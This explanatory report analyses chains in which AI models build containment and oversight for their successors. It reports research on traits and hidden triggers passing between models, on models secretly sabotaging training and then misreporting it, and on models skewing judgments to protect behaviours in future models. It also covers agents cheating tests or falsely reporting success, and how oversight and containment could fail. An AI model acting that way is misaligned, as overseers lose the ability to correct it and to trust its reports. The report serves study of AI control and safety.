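Later studies disagree about how easily traits pass between models. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the transfer to low-rank adapters, small sets of extra parameters that engineers can train while leaving the original model unchanged. The transfer disappeared when the researchers trained all of a model's parameters.

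Feng and colleagues found the same contrast when they trained students on about 26,000 lists of numbers from a cat-loving teacher. A student trained with the smallest adapter named the cat as its favorite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully trained student. They also found that full training can transmit the preference given far more data, so the effect is not limited to adapters. This result is more worrying because AI companies have plenty of data. *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) likewise found a stronger trace of the teacher's trait as the number of training examples rose from 10,000 to 60,000.

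Nief and colleagues also found that the trait depends on context. One student, trained on the output of a wolf-loving teacher, mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when it received the same general instructions as in training. Without those instructions, it mentioned them in 13%, close to the 9% for a model without the training. The effect is therefore weaker in general use, but a company could miss an inherited trait if its tests differ from the model's normal work.

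Some models barely show the effect. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) found very little change in two students based on Meta's Llama 3. Some traits, such as preferences for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, also did not transfer in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), and the researchers could roughly predict which traits would transfer.

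More complicated behaviour can also pass from teacher to student. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a question mentioned a woman's name. Students that learned only from the teacher's lists of numbers answered in French for 23.5% of such questions, and never for other questions. In another experiment, the teacher often cheated at a chess game it could not win fairly. Its students tried to cheat in 58% of games, compared with 11% for the original model.

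These students learned mostly from the teacher's probabilities for each possible next number, which carry more information than the lists alone. Dubiński and colleagues say their results prove that such transfer is possible, but they do not know how much it matters in commercial training. They also tried to pass an improved ability to count letters to a model from a different company, but that model gained nothing.

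However, a shared starting point is not strictly necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested this with two families of small models, Pythia and OLMo. They counted the students that preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every student in a comparison group did, and measured how much stronger the preference had become.

| Teacher and student | Students above the whole comparison group | Median rise among those students |
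|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia models with different starting parameters and order of training data | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 points |
| OLMo models with different starting parameters and training data | 37% | 2.5 points |
| One Pythia and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

The students in the table learned from lists of numbers. Tang and colleagues also tried a method in which the student writes ordinary text and the teacher supplies its own probabilities for each next word. With this method, sharing a starting model did not consistently help the preference transfer. Much of the preference passed through the teacher's probabilities for animal names, even though the text contained no animals. Companies increasingly train models this way, so using a new base model for N+1 may not be enough to keep it from inheriting faults.

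In the chain of handoffs, the danger is greatest if model N+1 is a further-trained version of the same base model as N and learns from text that N produced. It is smaller if the company trains N+1 from scratch, and smaller still if it keeps N's output out of the training data. Deleting suspicious text is not a reliable safeguard, because data that passes on a fault can look harmless, as lists of numbers do. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* offers some hope of detection, because its method roughly recovered the teacher's hidden instruction from the data, even when the student had learned nothing from it. It is less clear that the method would work for an aim that a model acquired in training and no one wrote down.

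### How much of the work models already do

AI models already do much of the work through which they could influence their successors. Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. It also estimated that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. The second figure is rougher because it relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

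Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude's share of the code added to the company's codebase rose from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025 to more than 80% in May 2026. Some of Claude's work directly affects how the company trains models. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster, and Claude found the setting responsible and confirmed a fix in about two hours.

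An automated Claude reviewer also reads each proposed code change before it is merged. When Anthropic tested the reviewer on old changes, it found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's chatbot website. This is an improvement on human review alone, but Claude is often reviewing its own work, and Anthropic says human review has become a bottleneck.

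gu-log's *Anthropic's Opus 4.6 Learned to Play Nice* (2026), a blog post about Anthropic's published assessment of the model, reports that developers under time pressure used Claude Opus 4.6 to debug its own evaluation infrastructure. There is no sign that the model did anything wrong, but an accidental error in such work could make a model look safer than it is, and the company might then use it to build containment for a stronger model.

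Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists automatic monitoring of how staff use Claude Code and monitoring of proposed code changes among the company's safeguards.

### Models that try to shape later models

Researchers have also tested whether models would interfere with training on purpose. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) ran 12 models through a simulation 20 times each. In the simulation, an AI company was about to train another model in a way the AI agent had objected to, and managers had overruled the objection.

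Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the training in 11 of its 20 runs. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 made one secret change. The other ten models made none in 200 runs, though most of them sometimes changed or paused the training without permission but told the team. In one of the Gemini runs, the model reported that the training had gone normally and admitted what it had done only when the project lead asked precise questions.

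Another experiment comes closer to inheritance. The researchers asked models to judge whether an AI model had followed its instructions. That model had refused on ethical grounds, for example to avoid helping with mass surveillance, so the correct answer was always "no". The judges also read that the company would use a "no" to train future models not to behave this way. Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong answer 85.6% of the time. When the researchers reversed the consequence, so that a "yes" would discourage the behaviour, it was wrong only 16.7% of the time.

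Several Claude models did much the same, and some wrote in their reasoning that they wanted to protect the behaviour in later models. Many people would sympathise with refusing to assist mass surveillance. But a company that relies on such judgments is unknowingly letting one model decide which traits the next one keeps.

Defining "following instructions" more precisely cut Mythos Preview's wrong answers to 6.7%. The model then gave no usable answer in about three-quarters of cases, mostly because it refused to judge, which is inconvenient but visible to the company.

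These results show what models can do under pressure but give little evidence of how often they do it. Lynch and colleagues looked for failures and adjusted the scenarios until they found some. Gemini 3.1 Pro's output also mentioned in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test. The judging experiment used subjects that Claude models tend to care about, so the lower error rates of other companies' models don't show that those models are more reliable in general. Those rates were between 1% and 14% for the four models with published figures.

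### Carelessness, outsiders and hidden aims

A builder might pass on a fault because of carelessness, tampering by an outsider, or hidden aims of its own. The evidence for these three causes differs a great deal.

Careless faults are common, and programs can inherit them, as the proof checker lean4lean did from Lean's kernel. Nobody has published a case in which an AI builder's careless mistake passed from one model's containment to the next, but it would be surprising if this never happened, because engineers reuse code. Since these mistakes aren't deliberately hidden, ordinary testing and a fresh reviewer have a fair chance of finding them.

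Outsiders have compromised builders too, though the known cases involve ordinary programming tools. wiert.me's *Ken Thompson* (2016), a post on a programmer's blog, mentions viruses that spread through Delphi in 2009 and Apple's Xcode in 2015. With AI models, the concern is that someone might plant harmful behaviour through the training data. NDTV (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that it expects such hidden behaviours to be "especially difficult to catch". The experiment with French-speaking students shows that a hidden rule can pass from one model to another, at least in the laboratory. Together, these separate results suggest, but do not demonstrate, that an outsider could corrupt a chain of builder models this way.

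No one has publicly reported a real builder model that deliberately passed a fault to its successor. The evidence comes from simulations and from companies' assessments of their own models. In an October assessment, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that misaligned actions by Anthropic's models would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe.

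Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, considered specific ways a model might do harm. METR (2026), which reviewed the report, lists eight. Two directly involve future models: leaving flaws in code that would help a future misaligned model, and corrupting a future model's training data. Others include sabotaging safety research or quietly doing it badly.

Anthropic argued, in part, that Opus 4.6 could not undermine the assessment of its own alignment because it was unreliable on complex tasks. This argument depends on the model's weakness, so it will not hold as models improve. *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude's success rate on the most open-ended programming tasks rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026. A later risk report, from August, raised the level of risk. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats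 with its bioweapon filters off* reports that senior staff argued on both sides of that decision.

Hidden aims are the hardest of the three to guard against, because a builder with them could choose faults its usual reviewers tend to miss. Wheeler's test suggests the right kind of protection, a comparison with something the suspect did not make. A company could keep model N's output and judgments out of N+1's training, have people or another developer's model check the tests, and compile the containment with tools N has never modified. All of this takes time and labour that the company hoped to save by using a builder model.

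## How do the odds change as handoffs accumulate?

A chain of handoffs succeeds only if every step succeeds. If the steps are independent, the chain's chance of success is the product of the chances for each step. For example, if each step works 95% of the time, a chain of 20 steps works only 36% of the time.

### Counting the steps

If the first builder is trustworthy, the company needs five steps to succeed to contain every model up to N+3. Three containers must hold, and two handoffs must go to trustworthy builders. Containing every model up to N+10 takes ten containers and nine handoffs, or 19 steps.

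| Chance that each step works | All 5 steps work (up to N+3) | All 19 steps work (up to N+10) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 14% |
| 95% | 77% | 38% |
| 99% | 95% | 83% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% |

When the risks are small, adding them gives nearly the same answer as multiplying the chances. Nineteen steps with a 0.1% risk each carry a total risk of about 1.9%. A company willing to accept a 1% risk for the whole chain up to N+10 could therefore allow only about 0.05% per step.

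A chain that ends early because the tests are inconclusive does no harm. Failures are dangerous when nobody notices them, because the company then starts the next round as if the last one had worked.

### Steps that depend on one another

Real steps are unlikely to be independent. The general rule, which always holds, multiplies the chance that each step works given that all the earlier ones did:

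P(all work) = P(1) × P(2, given 1) × P(3, given 1 and 2) × …

If five steps each have a 90% chance of working and are independent, all five work 59% of the time. If every failure has the same cause, the steps all work or all fail together, so the chance that they all work is 90%, and adding more steps doesn't lower it. If no two steps ever fail together, each step fails in a different tenth of the cases, so all five work only 50% of the time. Any other kind of dependence gives a result between 50% and 90%.

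A chain of handoffs breaks if any step fails, so it is more likely to hold if failures share a cause and tend to happen together than if they are independent. For example, the company's tests for hidden aims might work on every model or on none. Bad tests would then add risk at the first handoff but no further risk at later ones. A shared cause of failure does, however, make a second reviewer less useful.

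Dependence can also make a chain worse. Suppose model N builds logging that misses some of what model N+1 does. That might not help N+1 escape, but the company would judge N+1 on poorer evidence and be more likely to let it build the next model's containment when it should not be trusted to. But engineers may also learn from each round and do the next one better. Without results from a real chain, it is hard to know which effect would be larger.

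### Rating the overseer and the overseen

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to quantify such a chain. They study "nested scalable oversight", in which a trusted model oversees a stronger untrusted one, which then becomes the trusted model in the next step. Their work is about oversight in general and doesn't have models build containers, but the chain has the same structure.

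They treat each step as a game between an overseer and the more capable model it oversees, and rate both sides with the Elo system from chess. If the overseer's rating is G and the other model's is H, the overseer wins with probability:

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

Two players with equal ratings each win half the time. A player rated 400 points higher wins about 91% of games, or ten for every one it loses.

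Every model also has a rating for general ability, which Engels and colleagues take from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard of chatbots. They assume that skill at a particular game depends on general ability in three stages. Below a certain level, a model cannot play properly, and small improvements in general ability make no difference. Above that level, each extra point of general ability adds a fixed amount to the model's rating in the game. Eventually the model plays as well as possible and its rating stops rising, as in tic-tac-toe, where two perfect players always draw.

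The researchers checked this on a simple counting game with a known best strategy. The models' ratings mostly followed the three stages, with some exceptions among the weaker models.

In the middle stage, overseers and the models they oversee may gain different amounts from each extra point of general ability. The later steps of a chain become easier if the overseers gain more, and harder if the models they oversee do.

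### When smaller steps help

A company can move to a much more capable model in one step or several. Smaller steps make each new model easier for its overseer to contain, but containment has to succeed more times.

The calculation is simplest if both sides gain one point in the game for each point of general ability. Let A be the gap in general ability between the first overseer and the final model. Let D be the gap between them in the game itself, meaning the final model's rating minus the first overseer's. The final model's extra general ability accounts for A points of its rating, so if the two were equally able, its lead would be D − A. If the company divides the gap into n equal steps, the overseen model is A/n points more able than its overseer each time, and its lead is D − A + A/n. Both sides improve together, so this lead is the same at every step, and the chance that the overseer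 wins all n games is:

p(n) = [1 / (1 + 10^((D − A + A/n)/400))]ⁿ

The table shows the result for a general gap of 400 points and two values of D.

| Number of steps | D = 0 | D = 400 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 9.1% |
| 2 | 57.7% | 5.8% |
| 3 | 55.7% | 3.2% |
| 4 | 52.0% | 1.7% |

When D is 0, the overseer would have a 400-point advantage over a model of equal general ability. With one step, the other model's greater ability cancels this advantage, so each side has an even chance of winning. With two steps, the overseer wins each game 76% of the time and both games 57.7% of the time. With three, it wins each game 82% of the time, but its chance of winning all three is slightly lower than its chance of winning both games with two steps.

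When D is 400, neither side has an advantage at equal ability. Dividing the gap into more steps still improves the overseer's chance in each game, from 9% with one step to 24% with two, but never above 50%. With very small steps, each game is close to a coin toss, and the overseer has to win all of them.

A little algebra shows that one step is always best in this case. Let y be the number for which yⁿ = 10^(A/400). The overseer's chance is 1/(1 + yⁿ) with one step and 1/(1 + y)ⁿ with n steps. Multiplying out (1 + y)ⁿ gives 1 + yⁿ plus other positive terms, so the denominator is larger with n steps and the chance is smaller. Engels and colleagues prove the same result with calculus, and their numerical results suggest that one step is also best when the overseer is at a disadvantage.

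With a general gap of 400 points, two steps are better than one only if the overseer's advantage at equal ability is more than about 174 points. In some of the cases that Engels and colleagues calculated, where the advantage was very large, dividing the gap raised the overseer's chance of success from about 5% to about 95%.

### Results from four games

Engels and colleagues rated real language models in early 2025 by having them play four games. They fitted lines to the results and used the lines to calculate how well a chain would do across a general gap of 400 points, with the best number of steps for each game.

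| Game | Chance that oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
| Judging a debate between two models | 51.7% |
| Identifying a hidden opponent in a group | 13.5% |
| Finding a flaw planted in a program | 10.0% |
| Stopping an AI's escape in a role-play | 9.4% |

The debate result is less impressive than it looks, because a judge who guessed at random would be right half the time. In the other games, an overseer acting at random would almost never win. The odds generally got worse as the gap widened.

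These are calculations, since nobody ran a chain in which the winner of one game became the overseer in the next. The models' general ratings ran from 1,103 to 1,377, a gap of 274 points at most, so the researchers had to assume that the fitted lines continue to a gap of 400.

Engels and colleagues acknowledge several other weaknesses. Their calculation ignores the possibility that errors in one step make errors in the next more or less likely. The models misbehaved because the researchers told them to, and a model that training had made deceptive might act differently. Chatbot Arena is an imperfect measure of ability. Describing an escape in a role-play is also much easier than carrying one out.

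Two later papers cite this work but address different problems. *Confirmation bias* (2025) mentions it as background on how oversight changes with models' ability. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) offers formal guarantees for overseeing an agent that takes many actions in sequence, and describes its approach as complementary. Such guarantees would help within a single round, but would not show that the agent is fit to oversee its successor.

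### From games to containers

The percentages from these games don't estimate how often a contained model would escape, because the overseer in a game has to respond to whatever the other model does, while a containment builder finishes its work beforehand.

The closest equivalent to a flawless container in Engels and colleagues' theory is the flat stage at the top of the skill curve. For example, N+5 could do no better than N+1 against the verified gate as long as the proof's assumptions hold, whereas an ordinary sandbox sets no such limit.

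In the game about planted flaws, the stronger model writes the code and the weaker one inspects it, which reverses the roles in the containment plan. This resembles the situation after a handoff, when N+1 has become the builder and the company asks N to review its work. As models' general ability rose, they became much better at planting flaws but only a little better at finding them. The attackers improved because they produced a working flaw more often, and the stronger models' flaws were no harder to spot.

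A contained model may also have weeks to look for a way out, as OpenAI's agents did in the summer of 2026, whereas each game produces one result. More time gives the model more chances to escape and staff more chances to catch it trying, but the games measure neither effect.

General ability is also a poor measure of the size of a step, because a model's hacking skill may improve much faster than its rating on a general leaderboard.

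The theory's most useful result for containment is that, however finely a company divides the capability gap, a builder's chance of containing its successor cannot exceed its chance of containing a model exactly as capable as itself. The company can estimate this upper limit by having another copy of the builder attack the finished container. Claude Opus 4.6 found further flaws in Firefox when Mozilla gave it better search tools, so a builder can evidently leave flaws that an equally capable model would find.

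### The half-life of control

Engels and colleagues also consider what happens if people have to succeed at oversight again and again. They assume that a failure at any point means permanent loss of control. If the risk each time is r, the chance of still being in control after k attempts is (1 − r)ᵏ. This chance falls to one half after:

k = log(½) / log(1 − r)

They call the time this takes the control half-life. In their version, each attempt is a complete run of nested oversight, but the same formula applies to individual handoffs if each carries the same risk.

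| Risk of failure per handoff | Handoffs until the chance of control is one half | If a handoff takes place every six months | If a handoff takes place every three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.6 | 3.3 years | 1.6 years |
| 1% | 69 | 34 years | 17 years |
| 0.1% | 693 | 346 years | 173 years |

A half-life of 34 years means a 50% chance of losing control within that time. Other dangerous industries have much stricter safety standards. Engels and colleagues mention an American standard for nuclear reactors that requires the risk of core damage to be below one in 10,000 per year. To match it, a company making two handoffs a year would need to keep the risk at each one below one in 20,000.

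The assumption that every failure is permanent is pessimistic. OpenAI's agents got out, but staff eventually stopped them. If one handoff in ten fails, but staff find and repair nine out of ten failures before they do lasting harm, the risk of permanent loss is 1% per handoff, and the half-life rises from 6.6 handoffs to 69. Detecting failures can therefore protect a chain as much as preventing them, provided that the contained model has not tampered with the logs staff rely on.

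The other doubtful assumption is that the risk stays the same at every handoff. Suppose it starts at 1%. If it doubles with each handoff, the chance of continued control falls below one half after six handoffs. If it halves each time, the chance stays above 98% however long the chain is. A company planning a long chain therefore needs evidence that the risk is falling, not just that it is low at the first handoff.

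### What faster progress does to the odds

Faster progress makes a chain of handoffs harder to sustain. If the company hands over on the same schedule, each new model is further ahead of the one that builds its containment. If it hands over more often to keep the gaps the same size, engineers have less time to check each handoff.

Progress seems to have sped up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's staff spent 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The Associated Press report *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR's finding that Anthropic's benchmark progress in the past year matched that of the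 previous two years.

The estimate is uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of an index combining many benchmarks have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the figure to 1.4. METR would not be surprised if the true rate were nearer 1.3 or 3 times the old one.

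METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI's help with research accounts for about 80% of it. Outsiders cannot fully check these conclusions because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. A separate Epoch AI study fitted trends to four measures of AI capability and found strong evidence of acceleration in three, so the acceleration is probably real, though its size is unclear.

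The formula for equal rates of improvement gives a rough estimate of what could happen if the yearly gain in general ability doubled. Suppose a company's models used to gain 400 points a year, and the overseer has a 400-point advantage when its general ability equals that of the model it oversees. With four handoffs a year, each across a gap of 100 points, the company would have a 52% chance of getting through the year without a failure. Now suppose its models gain 800 points a year instead.

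| One year of progress | Chance that every handoff succeeds |
|---|---|
| 400 points, four handoffs | 52% |
| 800 points, four handoffs | 33% |
| 800 points, eight handoffs | 27% |

These numbers are only illustrative, since METR did not measure progress in Elo points and nobody knows how large a builder's advantage is. They also assume, in the company's favor, that the faster schedule doesn't reduce this advantage, though much of it comes from having time to test and repair the work. If the rush reduced the advantage from 400 points to 300, the chance of getting through eight handoffs would drop from 27% to 11%.

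METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, meaning those with results that a computer or a language model can grade. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that it may not apply to more complicated work. Breaking into a computer and writing a proof that a checker will accept both have clear results, but a decision about whether a model is trustworthy can't be checked against a known answer. Both attackers and builders may therefore be improving faster than the people and tools that have to approve each handoff.

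It may also be hard to tell how large each step is. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. Companies can also misjudge their own pace. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. According to Chan and Huamani, METR also thought the public version of Anthropic's August report understated the acceleration.

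If AI's contribution to research keeps growing, the pace could rise further. A simple extrapolation in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. METR found no bottleneck that would obviously prevent more acceleration, but also reported that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training by itself. If Cotra's extrapolation were right, a chain designed around a handoff every six months would have very little time to adapt.

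Moving researchers from capabilities to safety would help, but might not be enough. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) models a race in which capabilities and oversight compete for labour. In one example, oversight's share of labour rises as models improve, reaching 90% by the time capability has grown a hundredfold. That is just enough to prevent runaway growth in capabilities, yet oversight still falls behind. The example assumes that oversight research benefits less from extra labour, and gets harder more quickly, than capabilities research does. Nobody has established that this is true, and the paper recommends measuring both.

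A company can also make handoffs less often. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in September for AI companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety measures could catch up. If a company waited a year between handoffs instead of six months, and its models improved half as fast, the gaps would stay the same size and the half-life would double in calendar time. The risk at each handoff would fall only if engineers used the extra months to examine the container and the model inside it.

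## When does handing the work to the next model stop being justified?

Successfully containing a model does not show that the model is trustworthy. Suppose model N+1 has worked for a year in containment that nobody has managed to break. The company still does not know what N+1 would do with the powers it would need to build containment for the next model, because N+1 has never had them.

Good containment can make a clean record less informative, because a disloyal model has little reason to attempt sabotage if the container looks unbreakable. Suppose the company initially thinks there is a 10% chance that N+1 would sabotage its work if it could get away with it. If a disloyal model had a 50% chance of making an attempt during the year, and staff would notice, a year without an attempt would lower the company's estimate to about 5%. If the chance of an attempt were only 2%, the same clean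 year would lower the estimate only to 9.8%.

The company should still build the best container it can, since a more informative record is not worth an escape. But it needs other evidence about N+1 before using N+1 to build the next container.

### Trust that rests on weakness runs out

Later builders have to be stronger than the first, so at some point in the chain the company can no longer trust the builder on the grounds that it is too weak to hide sabotage. Even if that model behaves exactly as its predecessors did, the company needs another reason to trust it.

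*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) mentions that AISI researchers have produced a template for arguing, in a safety case, that a model is incapable of dangerous hacking. In a safety case, developers set out their reasons and evidence for believing that people can safely use a system for a given purpose. The paper criticises research on alignment safety cases for paying too little attention to the whole life of a system, which safety engineers in other industries do consider. That criticism matters a great deal for arguments from weakness, because such an argument may be sound when the company approves model N and wrong a few months later if engineers have since given N better tools.

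### When honest research misleads

The company could ask model N to help gather evidence about N+1, much as it asked N to build the container. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by four researchers at AISI, argues that this could go badly wrong even if N is entirely honest.

One danger is sabotage. Another is that model N and the people working with it find no way to align model N+1, though the company would then at least know it had failed. The paper concentrates on a third danger, research that looks convincing but is wrong, because nobody would know to stop.

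The estimate of the risk that N+1 is scheming has to be both low and calibrated, meaning that about 1% of the risks researchers put at 1% turn out to be real. If N+1 is going to take over the research, the company also needs to estimate whether people will be able to judge N+1's work well enough to assess N+2. A company could therefore have good reason to run N+1 but not to let it take over the research.

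Some research tasks are "crisp", meaning that experts agree on what counts as success, as with a mathematical proof or the code for an experiment. Others are "fuzzy", such as deciding what a paper's results imply. People do some fuzzy tasks well, like recognising a bus in a photograph. The AISI researchers worry about those on which human judgement is systematically flawed, which they call hard to supervise. For example, most 19th-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible substance, the aether, so polling more of them would not have exposed the error. Physicists corrected it by continuing to do experiments. Alignment researchers may not get that chance, because a company that trusts an over-optimistic assessment could release a misaligned model before anyone finds the mistake.

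Judging what N+1 would do as a builder is a fuzzy task, unlike proving that a gate releases messages only to approved addresses. The company cannot settle the question by giving N+1 the chance to do serious harm and watching what happens, so researchers have to use substitutes, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models, and then judge how much the results reveal about N+1.

People make mistakes in such judgements too, but the paper gives several reasons to expect an AI model's mistakes to be harder to catch:

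- Developers train models to produce work that people approve of. This removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they don't.
- Models make mistakes that people would not think to look for. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model under test that it is in a test.
- Models produce so much research that reviewers have to hurry.
- Some arguments about very capable systems may be beyond human understanding.

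Mistakes can also spread. If agents invent their own measure of alignment and it is flawed, every later experiment that tries to improve the score will inherit the flaw.

The paper makes an argument and reports no experiments, and the examples it cites are cruder failures. When given impossible programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. These failures are fairly easy to catch because everyone knows the tasks are impossible. It is unknown whether subtler errors are as common, and by the paper's reasoning it would be hard to find out.

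### Ten papers that share an assumption

An assessment can also be wrong even when every piece of research in it is sound. The AISI researchers imagine that model N has written ten papers, each with some evidence that N+1 is not scheming. Someone who treats the papers as independent will conclude that the risk is very low. But all ten might assume the same theory of how AI models behave, and if that theory is wrong, the evidence in all ten fails.

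For illustration, suppose the company has no idea whether N+1 is scheming, so it starts at a 50% chance. Ten papers each report a result that is twice as likely if N+1 is not scheming as if it is. If the papers are independent, the odds against scheming double ten times, to 1,024 to 1, and the probability that N+1 is scheming falls to about 0.1%.

Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, and that in this case the results would look reassuring whatever N+1 was like. The probability of seeing ten reassuring results from a scheming model is then

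0.9 × (1/1,024) + 0.1 ≈ 0.101

times the probability of seeing them from a model that is not scheming. The risk comes out at 0.101/1.101, or about 9%, which is more than 90 times the first answer. Ten more papers that relied on the same theory would leave it at about 9%.

In practice, perhaps nobody knows that the papers share an assumption or how likely it is to be wrong. The connections can also change suddenly. For example, many papers might depend on the assumption that a model cannot interfere with its own training, and they would all lose their value at once if N+1 learned how to. The company could keep the connections simple by basing its assessment on a few key papers, but if model N chose them, the company would be relying on N's judgement instead.

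The paper considers two ways to train models to do this work better. Developers could train them on similar tasks with known answers and hope that the skill carries over, or break each hard judgement into easier ones that people can check. It finds unsolved problems with both. In the second approach, some of the smaller judgements would still be fuzzy, and existing methods for recombining them do not account for assumptions that the judgements share.

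### What automated researchers can already do

Models do much better when they have a test that shows whether they have succeeded. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 try to correct ten known faults in small models, including deception, flattery, power seeking and invented facts.

Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote a short paper about it before seeing any result. A second model checked whether the method broke the rules, for instance by copying a stronger model's answers. The agent then trained the faulty model for about half an hour on one processor, and a separate program scored it.

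Each fault had three to five tests. For each test, the program measured how much training had closed the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score. It then took the geometric mean of the results. A method that closed 80% of the gap on one test and 20% on another would score √(0.8 × 0.2), or 40%, and a method that failed to improve even one test would score zero. Methods that damaged the model's general abilities did not count.

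For all ten faults, the highest-scoring method also did better than no training on a test the agents did not know about. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, covering seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents because they could revise their methods and the human researchers could not, and because the agents' figure is the best of about 150 somewhat noisy scores.

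Another experiment is closer to a handoff. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data to correct all ten faults in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours, and with only about 2,400 examples, it raised that version's alignment score to 65%. The Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released after its full alignment training scored 72%.

This is good evidence that a weaker model can improve a stronger one's measured behaviour, but weaker evidence that a company could then trust the stronger model. The main experiments used an automated audit of the models' behaviour as an independent check, but here Sonnet 5 was working to improve the stronger model's score on such an audit. The early version had also already received some training relevant to alignment. A model that was hiding its aims would have a strong reason to do well on the audit. If model N writes model N+1's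 training data, it may also pass on its own faults.

The two papers are compatible. Chen and colleagues chose their task partly because tests fixed in advance could decide whether a method worked, and they cite the AISI paper on the danger of tasks without such tests. Their results show how much depends on the tests. When the agents worked to improve their score on a single test, the gains did not carry over to other tests. A monitor also caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%), mostly by resubmitting the same model in the hope of a lucky score. The true figure may be higher because the monitor could have missed some cases, though the researchers do not think the agents were trying hard to evade it.

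The faults that matter most to a company deciding on a handoff may have no test. Chen and colleagues point out that some failures are new, and that others were too minor in weaker models for anyone to write a test, so agents would have no test to work towards.

### Can trust correct itself?

If every handoff lost a little trustworthiness, a long chain would be bound to fail. Optimists think that good models might repair the losses.

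Joshua Clymer makes this argument by comparing AI agents with the human researchers they would replace. People also leak secrets, make mistakes and approve things without reading them, so the agents need only do better than people would. Clymer wants them to be more capable than people at everything the task requires, and at least as trustworthy. The argument that they would stay trustworthy is another induction:

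1. At the start, the agents behave at least as safely as human researchers. Part of behaving safely is trying to stay safe, so they keep testing one another for changes in behaviour.
2. The agents do not all go wrong in the same circumstances. If some begin to change, others notice, as a human overseer would have.
3. The agents therefore keep one another safe about as well as people would have done.
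4. If this is true at one stage of the work, it is also true at the next, and so on until the work is finished.

Clymer compares an AI system to a ball in a bowl. Each new task or model nudges the ball, and it rolls back to the middle if the nudges are small. Clymer does not know whether AI systems behave this way, but thinks AI agents could investigate the question as well as people could.

The second step looks weakest because copies of one model share their blind spots, and Clymer mentions that a persuasive idea could spread through all of them like a virus. The conclusion is also only a comparison between agents and people, so it would still hold if both were certain to fail.

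Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that developers know how to train a model to solve problems when they can check the answers, but here they need good advice that they cannot check. Clymer replied that if each step is small, each generation mainly has to ensure that the next is not faking good behaviour. He said most of the work left for people is preventing such faking in the first generations. Another participant asked what a company should do when it catches a model scheming. Training the model until the signs disappear would probably just make it better at hiding them. Someone else suggested discarding the model, training a new one by a different method and using the scheming detector only to check the result. That is better, though a company that discards enough models may eventually keep a scheming one that the detector misses.

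Redwood Research calls its version of the idea the "Basin of Good Deference". AI systems are in the basin if they are aligned, wise and competent enough to make their successors more so. The first systems do not have to be perfect, because later ones will improve on them. Its essay recommends handing over to models only slightly above the minimum ability required, and probably no more capable than the best human experts, since weaker models are easier to oversee and less likely to be scheming.

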